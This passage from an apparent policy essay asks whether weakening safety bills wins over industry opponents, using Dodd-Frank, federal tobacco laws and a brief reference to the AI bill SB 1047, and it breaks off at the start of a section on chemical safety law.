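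The critic has the better argument about getting a bill passed. He can name opponents who would have fought a stronger bill at least as hard, while Soares doesn't identify anyone who would have changed sides. The protest experiments also suggest that an extreme demand loses its advocates support without doing much for their moderate allies. But those experiments varied what a group asked for, not how plainly it described the danger, so they don't test Soares's central claim that strict rules will seem proportionate once people hear the danger stated plainly. A test of that claim would have to vary both the description of the danger and the strictness of the bill. The book's endorsements had partly won over the friend who helped write SB 1047, but even that friend noted that bluntness working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

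## Do companies stop fighting a bill once it is softened? Evidence from financial rules

A tougher SB 1047 probably wouldn't have won over the companies that lobbied against it. Sponsors who weaken a bill are betting that companies will put less effort into fighting a rule that costs them less. Whether they are right depends on why a company is fighting and what it could gain by stopping.

### Why a company might stand down

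*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) sorts companies' strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt them and by how much pressure for regulation they perceive. Its case study is the creation of the European Union's market in greenhouse gas permits.

| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would hurt the company | Oppose | Hedge |
| Rule would help the company | Stay out | Support |

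A company that hedges stops trying to prevent regulation and works for a version it can live with. Dilution lowers a rule's cost to a company, but if the company still loses from the rule, it has reason to keep opposing it or hedging. A carve-out can make a company want the bill to pass, because the company may gain from being exempt from a rule that its rivals must obey.

Companies can also gain on their rivals without an exemption, which is how critics explained Philip Morris's support for federal tobacco regulation. The 2009 climate bill divided several industries. *Enemy of My Enemy* gives the example of aluminum, where Alcoa advocated climate policy while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

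In *Breaking ranks* (2025), Drahos used 71 confidential interviews to study how American oil and gas companies responded to federal limits on leaks of methane, a greenhouse gas. Under President Obama, the industry publicly opposed the limits. When President Trump moved to repeal them, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation. Under President Biden, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, supported it too.

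Drahos chose this case because companies were reacting to much the same rule throughout, so softening can't explain why they changed their positions. Controlling leaks had become cheaper, investors were pressing for it, and some companies had already started. Dominion, a pipeline company, also wanted one national standard instead of different rules in each state. By the time Biden took office, federal regulation looked hard to avoid. But the companies were mostly saying whether they wanted a federal rule at all, so it is unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted.

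The interviews also suggest that companies worry about conceding first. One executive explained the industry's resistance under Obama: "If we give an inch, gosh knows where it will stop." A few companies privately favored regulation but stayed quiet because they didn't want to lose influence in their trade associations. A bill's sponsor could therefore satisfy a company without seeing any public sign of it.

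### Real support or making the best of it

When a company does announce its support, it may only be trying to avoid something worse. Hacker and Pierson warned in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that scholars often mistake this reluctant acceptance for a real preference. They were arguing with Peter Swenson, who thinks employers have often wanted social programs. In his account, large firms backed Social Security because they were already paying for pensions and smaller competitors weren't. He points out that employers expressed support in private as well as in public.

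"The 'Problem of Preferences'" (Broockman 2012) examines business support for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. In 1960, the American Medical Association (AMA) and business groups backed a small program for the elderly poor, hoping to head off a larger one. After Democrats won a landslide in 1964, Medicare looked almost certain to pass. The AMA spent nearly $1 million advertising a limited alternative, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said industry could strongly support a different alternative proposed by Republicans.

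Representative Wilbur Mills, who controlled the bill in the House, unexpectedly combined all three plans. The opponents' alternatives became the basis for Medicaid and for Medicare's coverage of doctors' visits. Broockman found that the opponents had never wanted Medicare and had changed their public position as its chances improved. He recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences. By that standard, a group that has really accepted a law should still accept it when a friendlier government offers a chance to weaken it.

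### A trade with small banks

The Dodd-Frank Act allows such a test because its opponents won concessions in 2009 and 2010 and later had several chances to weaken the law. The act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, restricted banks' trading for their own profit, and regulated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Its main sponsors were Representative Barney Frank and Senator Chris Dodd, the Democrats who chaired their chambers' banking committees.

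Some of the early concessions won little support. In September 2009 Frank dropped a requirement that lenders offer simple, "plain vanilla" products, but the American Bankers Association (ABA) kept opposing the bill. In early 2010 Dodd negotiated with Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, about putting the consumer bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of making it a separate agency. Dodd made the change, but Corker didn't support the bill, and the committee approved it 13 to 10 with no Republican votes.

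Frank got more in return for an exemption that small banks had demanded. According to American Banker's *CFPA*, their lobbyists asked him for months to keep the new agency's examiners out of their banks. In October 2009 his committee adopted an amendment by two Democrats, Brad Miller and Dennis Moore, that exempted almost 98 percent of institutions from direct oversight. In exchange, the small banks' lobby softened its opposition.

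*Huge Gains for Small Banks In Public Eye and Washington* (Hopkins, 2010) reports that the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which had led the effort, then became one of the few financial trade groups to support the House bill. The ABA, whose members include large banks, still opposed it. Its chief operating officer, Diane Casey-Landry, thought lawmakers were singling out community banks for praise to mute the opposition. She predicted that this would fail, as it did with the ABA but not with the ICBA.

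Consumers lost fairly little from the exemption. Small banks still had to follow the agency's rules, but their existing regulators would enforce them. Casey-Landry called it "an exemption in name only" because the House version let the agency overrule those regulators. The final law kept the exemption for banks and credit unions with up to $10 billion in assets. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that supported the law, reported that about three quarters of the agency's enforcement actions by mid-2015 were against nonbank companies, such as payday lenders. Most of its bank cases involved the largest banks.

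The exemption may have saved the bill in the House, which passed it 223 to 202 in December 2009. No Republican voted for it and 27 Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed if 11 more Democrats had switched to no. Hopkins reports that Frank gave in after Democrats began hearing from bankers in their districts. Mark Calabria, a former Republican Senate aide, told her that many undecided committee members came from areas where community banks were especially important. Nobody can say how many of those members would have voted no without the exemption.

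The ICBA had other reasons to support reform. One was a side payment to its members, a change in how banks pay for deposit insurance. In *What's There to Like?* (2010), written a week before Obama signed the law, the ICBA told members that the change would save them $4.5 billion over three years. It also welcomed stricter rules for Wall Street banks, which compete with its members. Some members were still writing to say that the law would ruin them.

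Dodd-Frank limited the fees that large banks collect when customers pay by debit card. Small banks were exempt, but they worried that competition would push their fees down too. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) recount in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* that the ICBA asked the Federal Reserve to require card networks to set separate rates for exempt banks. The Fed refused. While writing the rule, its officials had met individually with several large banks but no small ones. According to RISMedia, the ICBA kept fighting the fee limits, so Frank's trade had quieted its opposition to the consumer agency but not to the whole law.

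### Car dealers promised nothing

Car dealers arrange loans for many of their customers and often earn more when the interest rate is higher. They wanted a full exemption from the consumer bureau's authority. John Campbell, a California Republican who had run car dealerships, proposed one in Frank's committee, which approved it 47 to 21 in October 2009. Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Obama objected, and so did the Pentagon, because some dealers took advantage of soldiers. In May 2010 the Senate still voted 60 to 30 to tell its negotiators to support the exemption.

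*How predatory but legal auto loans are systematically taking advantage of people*, shared on the National Association of Consumer Advocates website, attributes the exemption to lobbying by two dealers' associations. Dealers argued that they hadn't caused the crisis. The economist Lawrence White told American Banker that this missed the point of a consumer agency, since dealers "aren't any better than anyone else on consumer issues."

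Campbell and Brownback both voted against the final bill. The exemption may have kept some Democrats' support, but the sponsors hardly chose it, because they had lost votes on it in both chambers. The exemption covered most dealers but not the banks and finance companies that buy dealers' loans. In 2013 the bureau warned those lenders that letting dealers mark up interest rates could lead to discrimination. Dealers campaigned against the warning even though most of them were exempt, and Congress canceled it in 2018.

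### Weaker limits on trading and derivatives

Large banks had more to lose, and weakening the bill did little to reduce their opposition. In January 2010 Obama proposed the Volcker rule, named after the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker, to stop banks from trading for their own profit and from investing in hedge funds and private equity funds. Senator Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican, wanted looser limits for financial firms in his state. The final law let banks invest up to 3 percent of their core capital in such funds, and Brown voted for it.

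Banks then turned to the regulators, who took until December 2013 to finish the rule. Kimberly Krawiec, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, found that financial firms' comments early in that process were longer, more detailed and more complex than those from others. Later changes to the law and the rules loosened the restrictions further.

The fight over derivatives went much the same way. In April 2010 Senator Blanche Lincoln, an Arkansas Democrat, proposed to make banks move their derivatives trading into separate companies or lose access to federal support. Moderate House Democrats and members from New York objected. In June, negotiators let banks keep most of this business, including contracts on interest rates and currencies, and required them to move only the riskier kinds.

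Banks then tried to get rid of what remained. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to repeal most of it. In December 2014 Congress attached similar language to a spending bill it had to pass to keep the government open. Weakening the provision in 2010 may have helped keep the support of moderate Democrats, but the banks that benefited did not accept what was left.

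### The last three senators

Brown's election had left Democrats with 59 votes in the Senate, one too few to end a filibuster. Robert Byrd of West Virginia then died in late June, and Russ Feingold of Wisconsin refused to support the bill because he thought it was too weak to prevent another crisis. That left 57 Democrats, so the sponsors needed three Republicans.

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor | Democrats against |
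|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2009 | 223–202 | 0 | 27 |
| Senate bill, May 2010 | 59–39 | 4 | 2 |
| House, final version, June 2010 | 237–192 | 3 | 19 |
| Senate, ending debate, July 2010 | 60–38 | 3 | 1 |
| Senate, final version, July 2010 | 60–39 | 3 | 1 |

Brown used his strong position twice. After negotiators finished the final version, he threatened to vote no because they had added a $19 billion charge on large banks and hedge funds to cover the law's costs. They reopened the talks and found the money elsewhere. This saved large financial firms money but didn't relax any limits on what they could do.

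The other two Republicans were the Maine senators Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe. Collins had won the provision she cared about most, tougher minimum capital requirements for large banks, which made the bill stricter. Snowe had secured a requirement that the consumer bureau consult small businesses before issuing certain rules. Fortune's *The war over consumer financial protection intensifies* (2011) notes that only two other agencies faced the same extra steps in writing rules. A council of financial regulators could also veto the bureau's rules if they threatened the stability of the financial system, and no other agency faced such a veto.

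Another Republican, Richard Shelby, got Democrats to drop a $50 billion fund that big firms would have paid into to cover the cost of closing failed ones. Republicans had attacked it as a bailout fund. The Senate approved the change 93 to 5. The deal ended a damaging argument about bailouts and helped debate move forward, but Shelby still voted against the bill.

Feingold's refusal shows that weakening a bill can lose the votes of legislators who want a stronger one. With his vote, Democrats would have needed only two Republicans and could have refused Brown's demands more easily. But Feingold wanted much tougher limits on large banks, and meeting his terms could have lost more than one vote on the other side.

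### Lobbying after the vote

A company that loses in Congress can then lobby the agencies that write the detailed rules. You (2014), in *Three Essays on Lobbying*, counted 398 rules that Dodd-Frank required agencies to write. She also matched federal lobbying reports filed from 1998 to 2012 with 174 House bills that became law between 2001 and 2010. Where the timing was clear, almost 44 percent of the reports covered lobbying after Congress's final vote. The share was still 37 percent when she included the unclear cases and treated lobbying in the same quarter as the vote as if it had come first.

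By 2012, 871 groups had filed 4,386 reports that mentioned Dodd-Frank. The companies and trade associations among them spent about $279 million.

| Group | Reports | Share of reports after the final vote | Spending | Share of spending after the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium firms | 221 | 51% | $7.0 million | 47% |
| Large and very large firms | 2,543 | 40% | $188.8 million | 36% |
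| Trade associations | 1,204 | 42% | $83.1 million | 42% |

Hye Young You explains the pattern with a model of firms in the same industry. Some of a law's benefits go to the whole industry, so a firm can let others lobby for them. Other benefits depend on details that Congress leaves open, and firms compete for these after the law passes. Expecting this competition, firms lobby less before the vote, especially when they are similar in size. If the same is true of firms trying to avoid a rule's costs, a vague bill may face less opposition in Congress and more at the agencies.

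These reports don't show whether a company was fighting the law. A bank might have been trying to weaken a rule, asking what it meant, or seeking an advantage over a competitor. You's study describes how two derivatives exchanges, CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, strongly opposed Dodd-Frank and then fought each other over how regulators should limit the size of traders' positions. The study's data also end in 2012, when agencies were still working on many of the rules.

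Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, tracked companies' stock prices in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under Dodd-Frank. He linked lobbying through meetings and written comments to unusual gains worth tens of billions of dollars, with larger gains for meetings. But companies that lobby may be the ones with the most at stake, so their stocks could react more strongly even if lobbying changed nothing.

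Carpenter and colleagues collected 264,709 public comments on proposed Dodd-Frank rules. Wealthier organizations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments in the explanations published with final rules. Their greater legal and technical expertise seemed to explain much of this advantage, while campaign donations did not. Shared text is an imperfect sign of influence, because an agency can repeat a company's argument in order to reject it. Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was more likely to cite organizations that had met with it or hired its former employees.

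The financial industry didn't always win. In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2016) found that small advocacy groups opposed it far more successfully than existing theories would predict. A sponsor who compromises in Congress may therefore protect more of her bill by making sure these groups have the money and expertise to keep working on it afterward.

### The 2018 rollback and the consumer bureau

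Opponents went back to Congress almost immediately. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone to lead the consumer bureau unless Congress weakened the bureau's powers. The bureau's enforcement actions had still returned $11.9 billion to 29 million consumers by the end of 2016, according to Type Investigations (2017).

Small banks also asked for more. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, whose family owned a community bank, sponsored a package of rule changes that the ICBA wanted, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Meet the banking caucus, Wall Street's secret weapon in Washington*. In 2015 Shelby attached a bill for community banks to legislation funding financial agencies, as American Banker's *Game-Changing Provision Added to Reg Relief Bill* reports.

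The largest rollback came in 2018, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. The law exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule and eased mortgage rules for small lenders. It also raised the size at which banks automatically faced Dodd-Frank's toughest supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31 with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus, and the House passed it 258 to 159 with 33 Democrats in favor.

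The ICBA supported the rollback, so its 2009 support for reform looks more like hedging than a lasting change of mind. But the 2018 law did not abolish the consumer bureau or repeal the Volcker rule for large banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, enough to have faced the toughest supervision under the original law. The Fed's review concluded that the changes after 2018 had weakened its supervision of such banks, and that the bank's managers and examiners had also made serious mistakes.

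The consumer bureau faced a bigger threat after Trump returned to office in 2025. Its acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop most of their work and tried to fire most of them, which led to a long court fight. The bureau gets its money from the Fed instead of from Congress's annual spending bills, but in July 2025 Congress cut the most it could receive from 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 percent, according to Capstone's *The Deregulatory Pendulum Swing*. Vought then argued that the Fed had no profits it could lawfully use to pay for the bureau. A judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and Vought requested $145 million for the bureau in January 2026. The bureau, which NACA's article calls "made-to-starve," started the year open but much weaker.

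### Did the exemptions make the law possible?

The case for the concessions is that the law passed the Senate with no votes to spare and that some of the concessions clearly won support. Brown got his changes and gave Democrats a vote they couldn't replace. The ICBA got its exemption and backed the House bill while most of the industry opposed it. If the bill had failed in July 2010, Democrats would have had to start over with a Republican House after the November elections, so a stronger version would probably not have become law for years.

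Others credit public pressure. *The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms* (Kastner, 2016) attributes the consumer bureau to a broad coalition of civil society groups with influential allies inside and outside Congress. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) discusses a theory that voters' anger during a crisis pushes lawmakers to pass major financial laws quickly. The timing offers some support for this view. The Volcker rule, Lincoln's derivatives proposal and the limits on debit card fees all entered the debate after Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat. If sponsors could add tough provisions with fewer votes, they may have conceded more than they needed to in 2009.

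Critics can also point out that nearly everyone who won a concession later asked for more. The concessions may still have worked, since the sponsors mainly needed opponents to stop fighting until the bill passed. A concession does lasting harm if it makes the next attack on the law easier. The ICBA said in 2010 that the law had set a precedent for treating community banks differently, and the popularity of small banks later helped win support for a bill that also freed much larger ones from strict rules. But without the exemption, small banks would have had more to complain about and probably just as much support in Congress.

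## What did tobacco control gain and lose by accommodating the industry?

Banks had to go back to Congress and the regulators to weaken Dodd-Frank, but cigarette companies were protected from the start because the first federal law on smoking also barred states and cities from requiring stronger warnings. Health groups have faced similar bargains several times since, and they still disagree about which ones were worth taking.

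### The warning label of 1965

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, ordered cigarette companies to put a health warning on packs and in advertisements. States and cities began considering their own rules.

Congress then passed a weaker measure, Senator Magnuson's Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. It required the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on each pack but no warning in advertisements. It also barred the FTC, states and cities from demanding more. The Senate passed it 72 to 5, and the House approved the final version 293 to 110 in July 1965. If the bill had failed, the FTC could have gone ahead with its stricter order, though the companies would probably have sued.

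The limits on advertising rules were due to expire in July 1969. As the date approached, federal regulators proposed taking cigarette commercials off the air, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. Congress responded with a second law, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It banned the commercials and strengthened the warning, but it also permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising for health reasons.

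*Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) counts both laws as long-term victories for the industry. Broadcasters had been giving free airtime to antismoking messages to balance the cigarette commercials, and the messages disappeared along with the commercials. The warnings also gave companies a defense in court. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the second law blocked claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising, although smokers could still sue for fraud. In 2001 the Court used the same provision to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools.

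The override was a greater loss than the mild wording because it left only Congress able to improve that wording. Congress did so in 1970 and 1984, but by 2009, according to Glantz and colleagues, American cigarette packs had the weakest warnings in the world.

Some people think Congress could have demanded much more in 1965. In July 1963, a public relations director at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson wrote that the industry was in a "grave crisis" and dreaded the Surgeon General's report. That shows the companies were frightened, but not that Congress had the votes for a tougher law.

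### The 1997 settlement and the McCain bill

By 1997, forty-one states had sued tobacco companies to recover what Medicaid had spent on treating smokers. On June 20 a group of state attorneys general announced a deal with the industry. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008), the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising, and pay fines if smoking among minors didn't fall by 60 percent in ten years. They would also accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996 and was defending that claim in court.

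In return, the deal would have ended class actions against the companies, prohibited new ones, and capped the damages the companies paid each year. It would also have required the FDA to hold trial-like hearings before ordering changes to cigarettes and to wait 12 years before proposing to eliminate nicotine.

Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the talks to represent public health. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes how other activists turned on him. Some, including Stanton Glantz, saw the deal as an industry trick and preferred to work through states and cities. Others, including former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, wanted a federal law but kept pushing for a tougher one.

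The deal needed an act of Congress. In November 1997, Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill that mirrored it. Over the winter, damaging company documents came out in a Minnesota court case, and many lawmakers no longer wanted to protect the industry from lawsuits. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a much stricter version 19 to 1 on April 1, 1998. *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane 1998) gives the bill's terms as they stood after the floor debate.

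| | Proposed settlement, June 1997 | McCain bill, June 1998 | State settlement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion |
| FDA authority | Yes, with tight limits | Yes, with fewer limits | None |
| Fines if too many minors smoke | Up to $2 billion a year | Up to $7 billion a year | None |
| Protection from lawsuits | No class actions, yearly cap on damages | No addiction lawsuits, yearly cap of $8 billion | Only from state and local governments' lawsuits |

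The companies withdrew their support, saying the bill would bankrupt them, and spent about $40 million on advertisements that called it a huge tax increase. On June 17 a Senate motion to end debate failed with 57 votes in favor and 42 against, three short of the 60 required. Oncology News International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* (1998) reports that 14 Republicans voted yes and two Democrats voted no. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* identifies the two Democrats as Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco-growing states.

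### Was the McCain bill too strict to pass?

The defeat of the McCain bill is evidence for making concessions. The companies had accepted tough rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits. When senators demanded more money and cut the protection, the companies attacked the bill, and it failed by three votes. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* attributes the defeat to demands for more money than the industry would accept. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who had filed the first state lawsuit, blamed partisan politics and "overreaching ... by everybody," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*.

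The failure of the 1997 deal delayed federal regulation of tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and Congress didn't grant it any until 2009. The companies' consent was unusually valuable because the Constitution protects advertising as speech. Under the deal, they would have signed contracts giving up some of that protection. Courts could have struck down a law that imposed the same limits without their agreement.

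But a bill that kept to the original deal might have failed too. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, introduced one that followed it closely, and it made no progress. President Clinton never endorsed the 1997 deal, and many health advocates opposed it. After the Minnesota documents came out, perhaps no version would have been acceptable to both the companies and 60 senators.

Concessions to Republicans didn't save the bill either. Time's *Up in Smoke* recounts that the majority leader, Trent Lott, told the bill's supporters it would have a much better chance if they allowed amendments cutting taxes for married couples and funding the fight against illegal drugs. Democrats disliked the tax cut but went along. Lott then withdrew his support, and opponents cited the amendments as proof that the bill had become bloated big government. McCain protested to his Republican colleagues that the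 bill now contained their two highest priorities.

The amendments were close to preemptive concessions, because Lott had predicted better odds of passage without promising his vote. The 1997 deal, by contrast, was a trade. So the episode suggests that sponsors should be careful about taking back what the other side got in a trade, but it gives little support for conceding before anyone has promised anything.

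Time does describe the industry as a large influence on Lott's decision to kill the bill. Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, told him that tobacco companies were promising to run advertisements defending Republican senators who killed it. Lott had first let the bill advance because he feared that Democrats would use its defeat against his party in the November elections. If the companies had still supported the bill, killing it would have been politically riskier for him. House Speaker Newt Gingrich was also anxious to avoid a fight with conservative voters before the elections, so three more votes in the Senate wouldn't have guaranteed a law.

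It is also unclear how much legal protection the bill still offered at the end. Redhead and Austin-Lane list the $8 billion cap among its terms, while The Christian Science Monitor reported that the limits on liability had been removed by the final vote. If the cap had been removed, the companies had even less reason to return.

### What the states got instead

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest cigarette companies. The other four states had already reached their own settlements, worth $40 billion over 25 years. The November agreement restricted some advertising and marketing but left out most of the wider measures proposed in 1997, including licenses for retailers and limits on indoor smoking. It also left almost everyone except state and local governments free to sue.

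States spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. Federal auditors cited by Redhead and Burrows found that about 3.5 percent of the payments from 2000 to 2005 went to tobacco control. The settlement still did some good, according to the Journal of the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use* (2004). Companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack, which made it harder for young people to take up smoking. The settlement also created a foundation whose "truth" advertisements many health experts credited with reducing teen smoking. But most of the foundation's money depended on the companies keeping 99.05 percent of the cigarette market after five years, and their share fell below that.

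*The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compares the terms of the rejected 1997 deal with later laws, regulations, settlements and court judgments to assess whether rejecting it was a missed opportunity. Advocates had since won many of the same policies and several stronger ones, with the major exception of FDA authority. This weakens the claim that health groups lost their only chance. But Glantz had been one of the deal's fiercest opponents, and counting policies adopted by 2004 doesn't show how many people would have avoided smoking if those policies had started in 1998.

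### Overriding local smoking rules

The advocates who preferred to work locally had good reason. Cities and counties passed many of the early limits on indoor smoking, and the industry struggled to fight in hundreds of places at once. It had more success in state capitals, where it promoted weak statewide laws that overrode local rules. In some states, health groups accepted an override to get a first statewide law.

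*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (2012) compared states as of the end of 2001, before any had a comprehensive smoke-free law. States that overrode local smoking rules had fewer local smoking ordinances, a smaller share of indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces, and smokers who were less supportive of smoke-free rules. Some of the difference may have existed anyway, since states where the industry is powerful are more likely to pass overrides.

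State laws that override local tobacco rules can take decades to repeal. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, which followed state and local laws from 1999 to 2021, found that 18 states overrode local rules on smoke-free workplaces at some point, 11 of them for the entire period. Illinois overrode new local smoking rules in 1989 and returned the power to local governments 16 years later, in 2005. Chicago passed an ordinance that December, and a strong statewide ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars took effect little more than two years later, in January 2008.

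An override doesn't prevent all stricter laws. Some local governments passed smoke-free workplace laws in 5 of the 11 states that had an override throughout, and some passed licensing laws for tobacco retailers in 8 of the 9 states with a lasting override on licensing. A state counts if even one local government acted, so these figures don't measure how many people the laws protected. A state can also adopt stricter rules itself without restoring local power. Florida overrode local smoking rules in 1985, but in 2002 its voters amended the state constitution to make most indoor workplaces smoke-free.

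Congress's ban on smoking in airliners shows that a weak first rule doesn't have to prevent a stronger one later. In 1988 the ban covered only flights of two hours or less, so smoking continued on most long flights. Congress extended it to flights of up to six hours the next year and to all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Glantz and colleagues call the ban the one clear public health victory over tobacco in Congress.

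### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, was among those that sued to stop the FDA from regulating tobacco, but it was also preparing for regulation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (2013) describes a 1999 internal presentation that recommended working with regulators on questions such as how to measure whether a product was less harmful. From 2000 the company campaigned for a law that would let the FDA regulate tobacco.

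McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used internal documents to explain the change. Philip Morris's bad reputation was hurting its stock price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. It also wanted people to see smoking as a risk that informed adults chose for themselves.

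UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) adds that Philip Morris planned to divide health groups and set itself apart from its competitors. The company's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

These documents show what Philip Morris hoped to gain, which may not be what it got. A law can help a company's image and still reduce smoking. But the documents suggest that the company wanted a law badly enough to accept some terms it disliked. Health groups could read this research by 2005, so they had some reason to bargain harder, but they couldn't know how strict a bill the company would have tolerated.

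### The 2009 law

The bill that became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act first appeared in 2004, after months of talks in which lawmakers tried to satisfy both health groups and Philip Morris. The House rejected a version that year. In 2008 it passed another, 326 to 102, but the Senate didn't take it up. In 2009 the Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, the House agreed 307 to 97, and President Obama signed it on June 22.

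Major health groups, including Myers's, supported the bill. According to Givel (2005), supporters of the 2004 version argued that FDA authority would "protect kids and save lives" by restricting advertising, telling people more about the dangers of tobacco, and making products less harmful. They also believed they couldn't win this authority without compromising with the industry, a reasonable belief after the 1998 defeat and the Supreme Court's ruling.

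Tobacco control advocates gained a lot from the 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, put into effect the limits on marketing to young people that the agency had issued in 1996, and required large graphic warnings on packs. It also gave states back much of their power over advertising, which undid part of the bargain from the 1960s. Lawsuits from tobacco companies delayed the graphic warnings for more than a decade.

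Glantz and colleagues opposed the compromise, but they thought health groups could accept the rules that stopped the FDA from eliminating nicotine or banning cigarettes outright. They objected more to provisions that would give the industry a lasting advantage, such as its seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. In 2006 a federal judge had found that the companies violated racketeering law and corrupted earlier research, partly through seats on a government advisory group.

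The law's concessions differ in whether someone can make up for them without going back to Congress.

| Concession in the 2009 law | What can still happen without a new federal law |
|---|---|
| Menthol exempt from the ban on flavored cigarettes | The FDA can ban it by rule, and states can ban its sale |
| The FDA cannot eliminate nicotine | The FDA can require a large reduction |
| The FDA cannot ban all cigarettes | States and cities can ban their sale |
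| States cannot set product standards, except for fire safety | Only the FDA can set them |
| The FDA must consider smuggling and technical feasibility | Companies can use these requirements to challenge its rules in court |
| The industry has three nonvoting seats on the 12-member advisory committee | The FDA cannot remove them |

Some local governments have used the powers they kept. Beverly Hills, for example, stopped nearly all tobacco sales in 2021.

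The critics also thought the terms were out of date. Sponsors had negotiated them when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. By 2009 Democrats controlled both, but the sponsors still started from the old compromise. In May 2009 an appeals court upheld the racketeering ruling, and Glantz and colleagues pointed out that the sponsors hadn't even used that decision to remove the industry's advisory seats.

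The 79 Senate votes for the bill suggest that its sponsors could have asked for more, although some senators may have voted yes only because the bill was moderate or Philip Morris supported it. Still, the critics have a strong point about timing. A concession needed to get a bill started in 2004 may no longer have been needed in 2009, and the sponsors could have tested support for a few stricter provisions before the final vote.

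### Menthol after 2009

Menthol was the most important flavor that the law left on the market. About 70 percent of the cigarettes African Americans smoked at the time contained it. Exempting menthol made the law less strict, but the FDA kept the power to end the exemption. The industry's seats on the agency's advisory committee didn't prevent the committee from concluding in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

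The FDA didn't propose a ban until 2022. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments to kill* (2026) reports that the agency received 175,000 comments in three months, 97 percent of them form letters against the ban. Almost half the letters used language from campaigns run by Reynolds American or Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. The Biden administration shelved the proposal, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

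The letters may not have decided the matter. The White House was facing an election and was worried about how Black voters would react, and civil rights groups were divided. Still, Altria's support for regulation had limits. It had backed a law that gave the FDA power over menthol, then organized opposition when the agency tried to use that power.

The FDA's approach also depends on who runs the agency. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the FDA is loosening its rules on new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more products to market.

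Some states have gone further on menthol because the 2009 law let them keep regulating sales. Massachusetts banned the sale of menthol cigarettes in 2020, and California did so in 2022 after its voters upheld the ban. But the law leaves states much less room to make cigarettes less addictive. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a nationwide cap on nicotine, and a state that wants one has to wait for the agency to finalize the rule.

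## Did compromise produce working chemical safety laws?

Chemical makers, like cigarette companies, have wanted federal law to limit what states can do. In 2016 Democrats in Congress accepted some limits on states in return for a stronger federal regulator. The deal is probably the best American case for compromising on a safety bill, although the 1976 law it repaired was also a compromise and had barely worked.

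### The 1976 act and the chemicals it left alone

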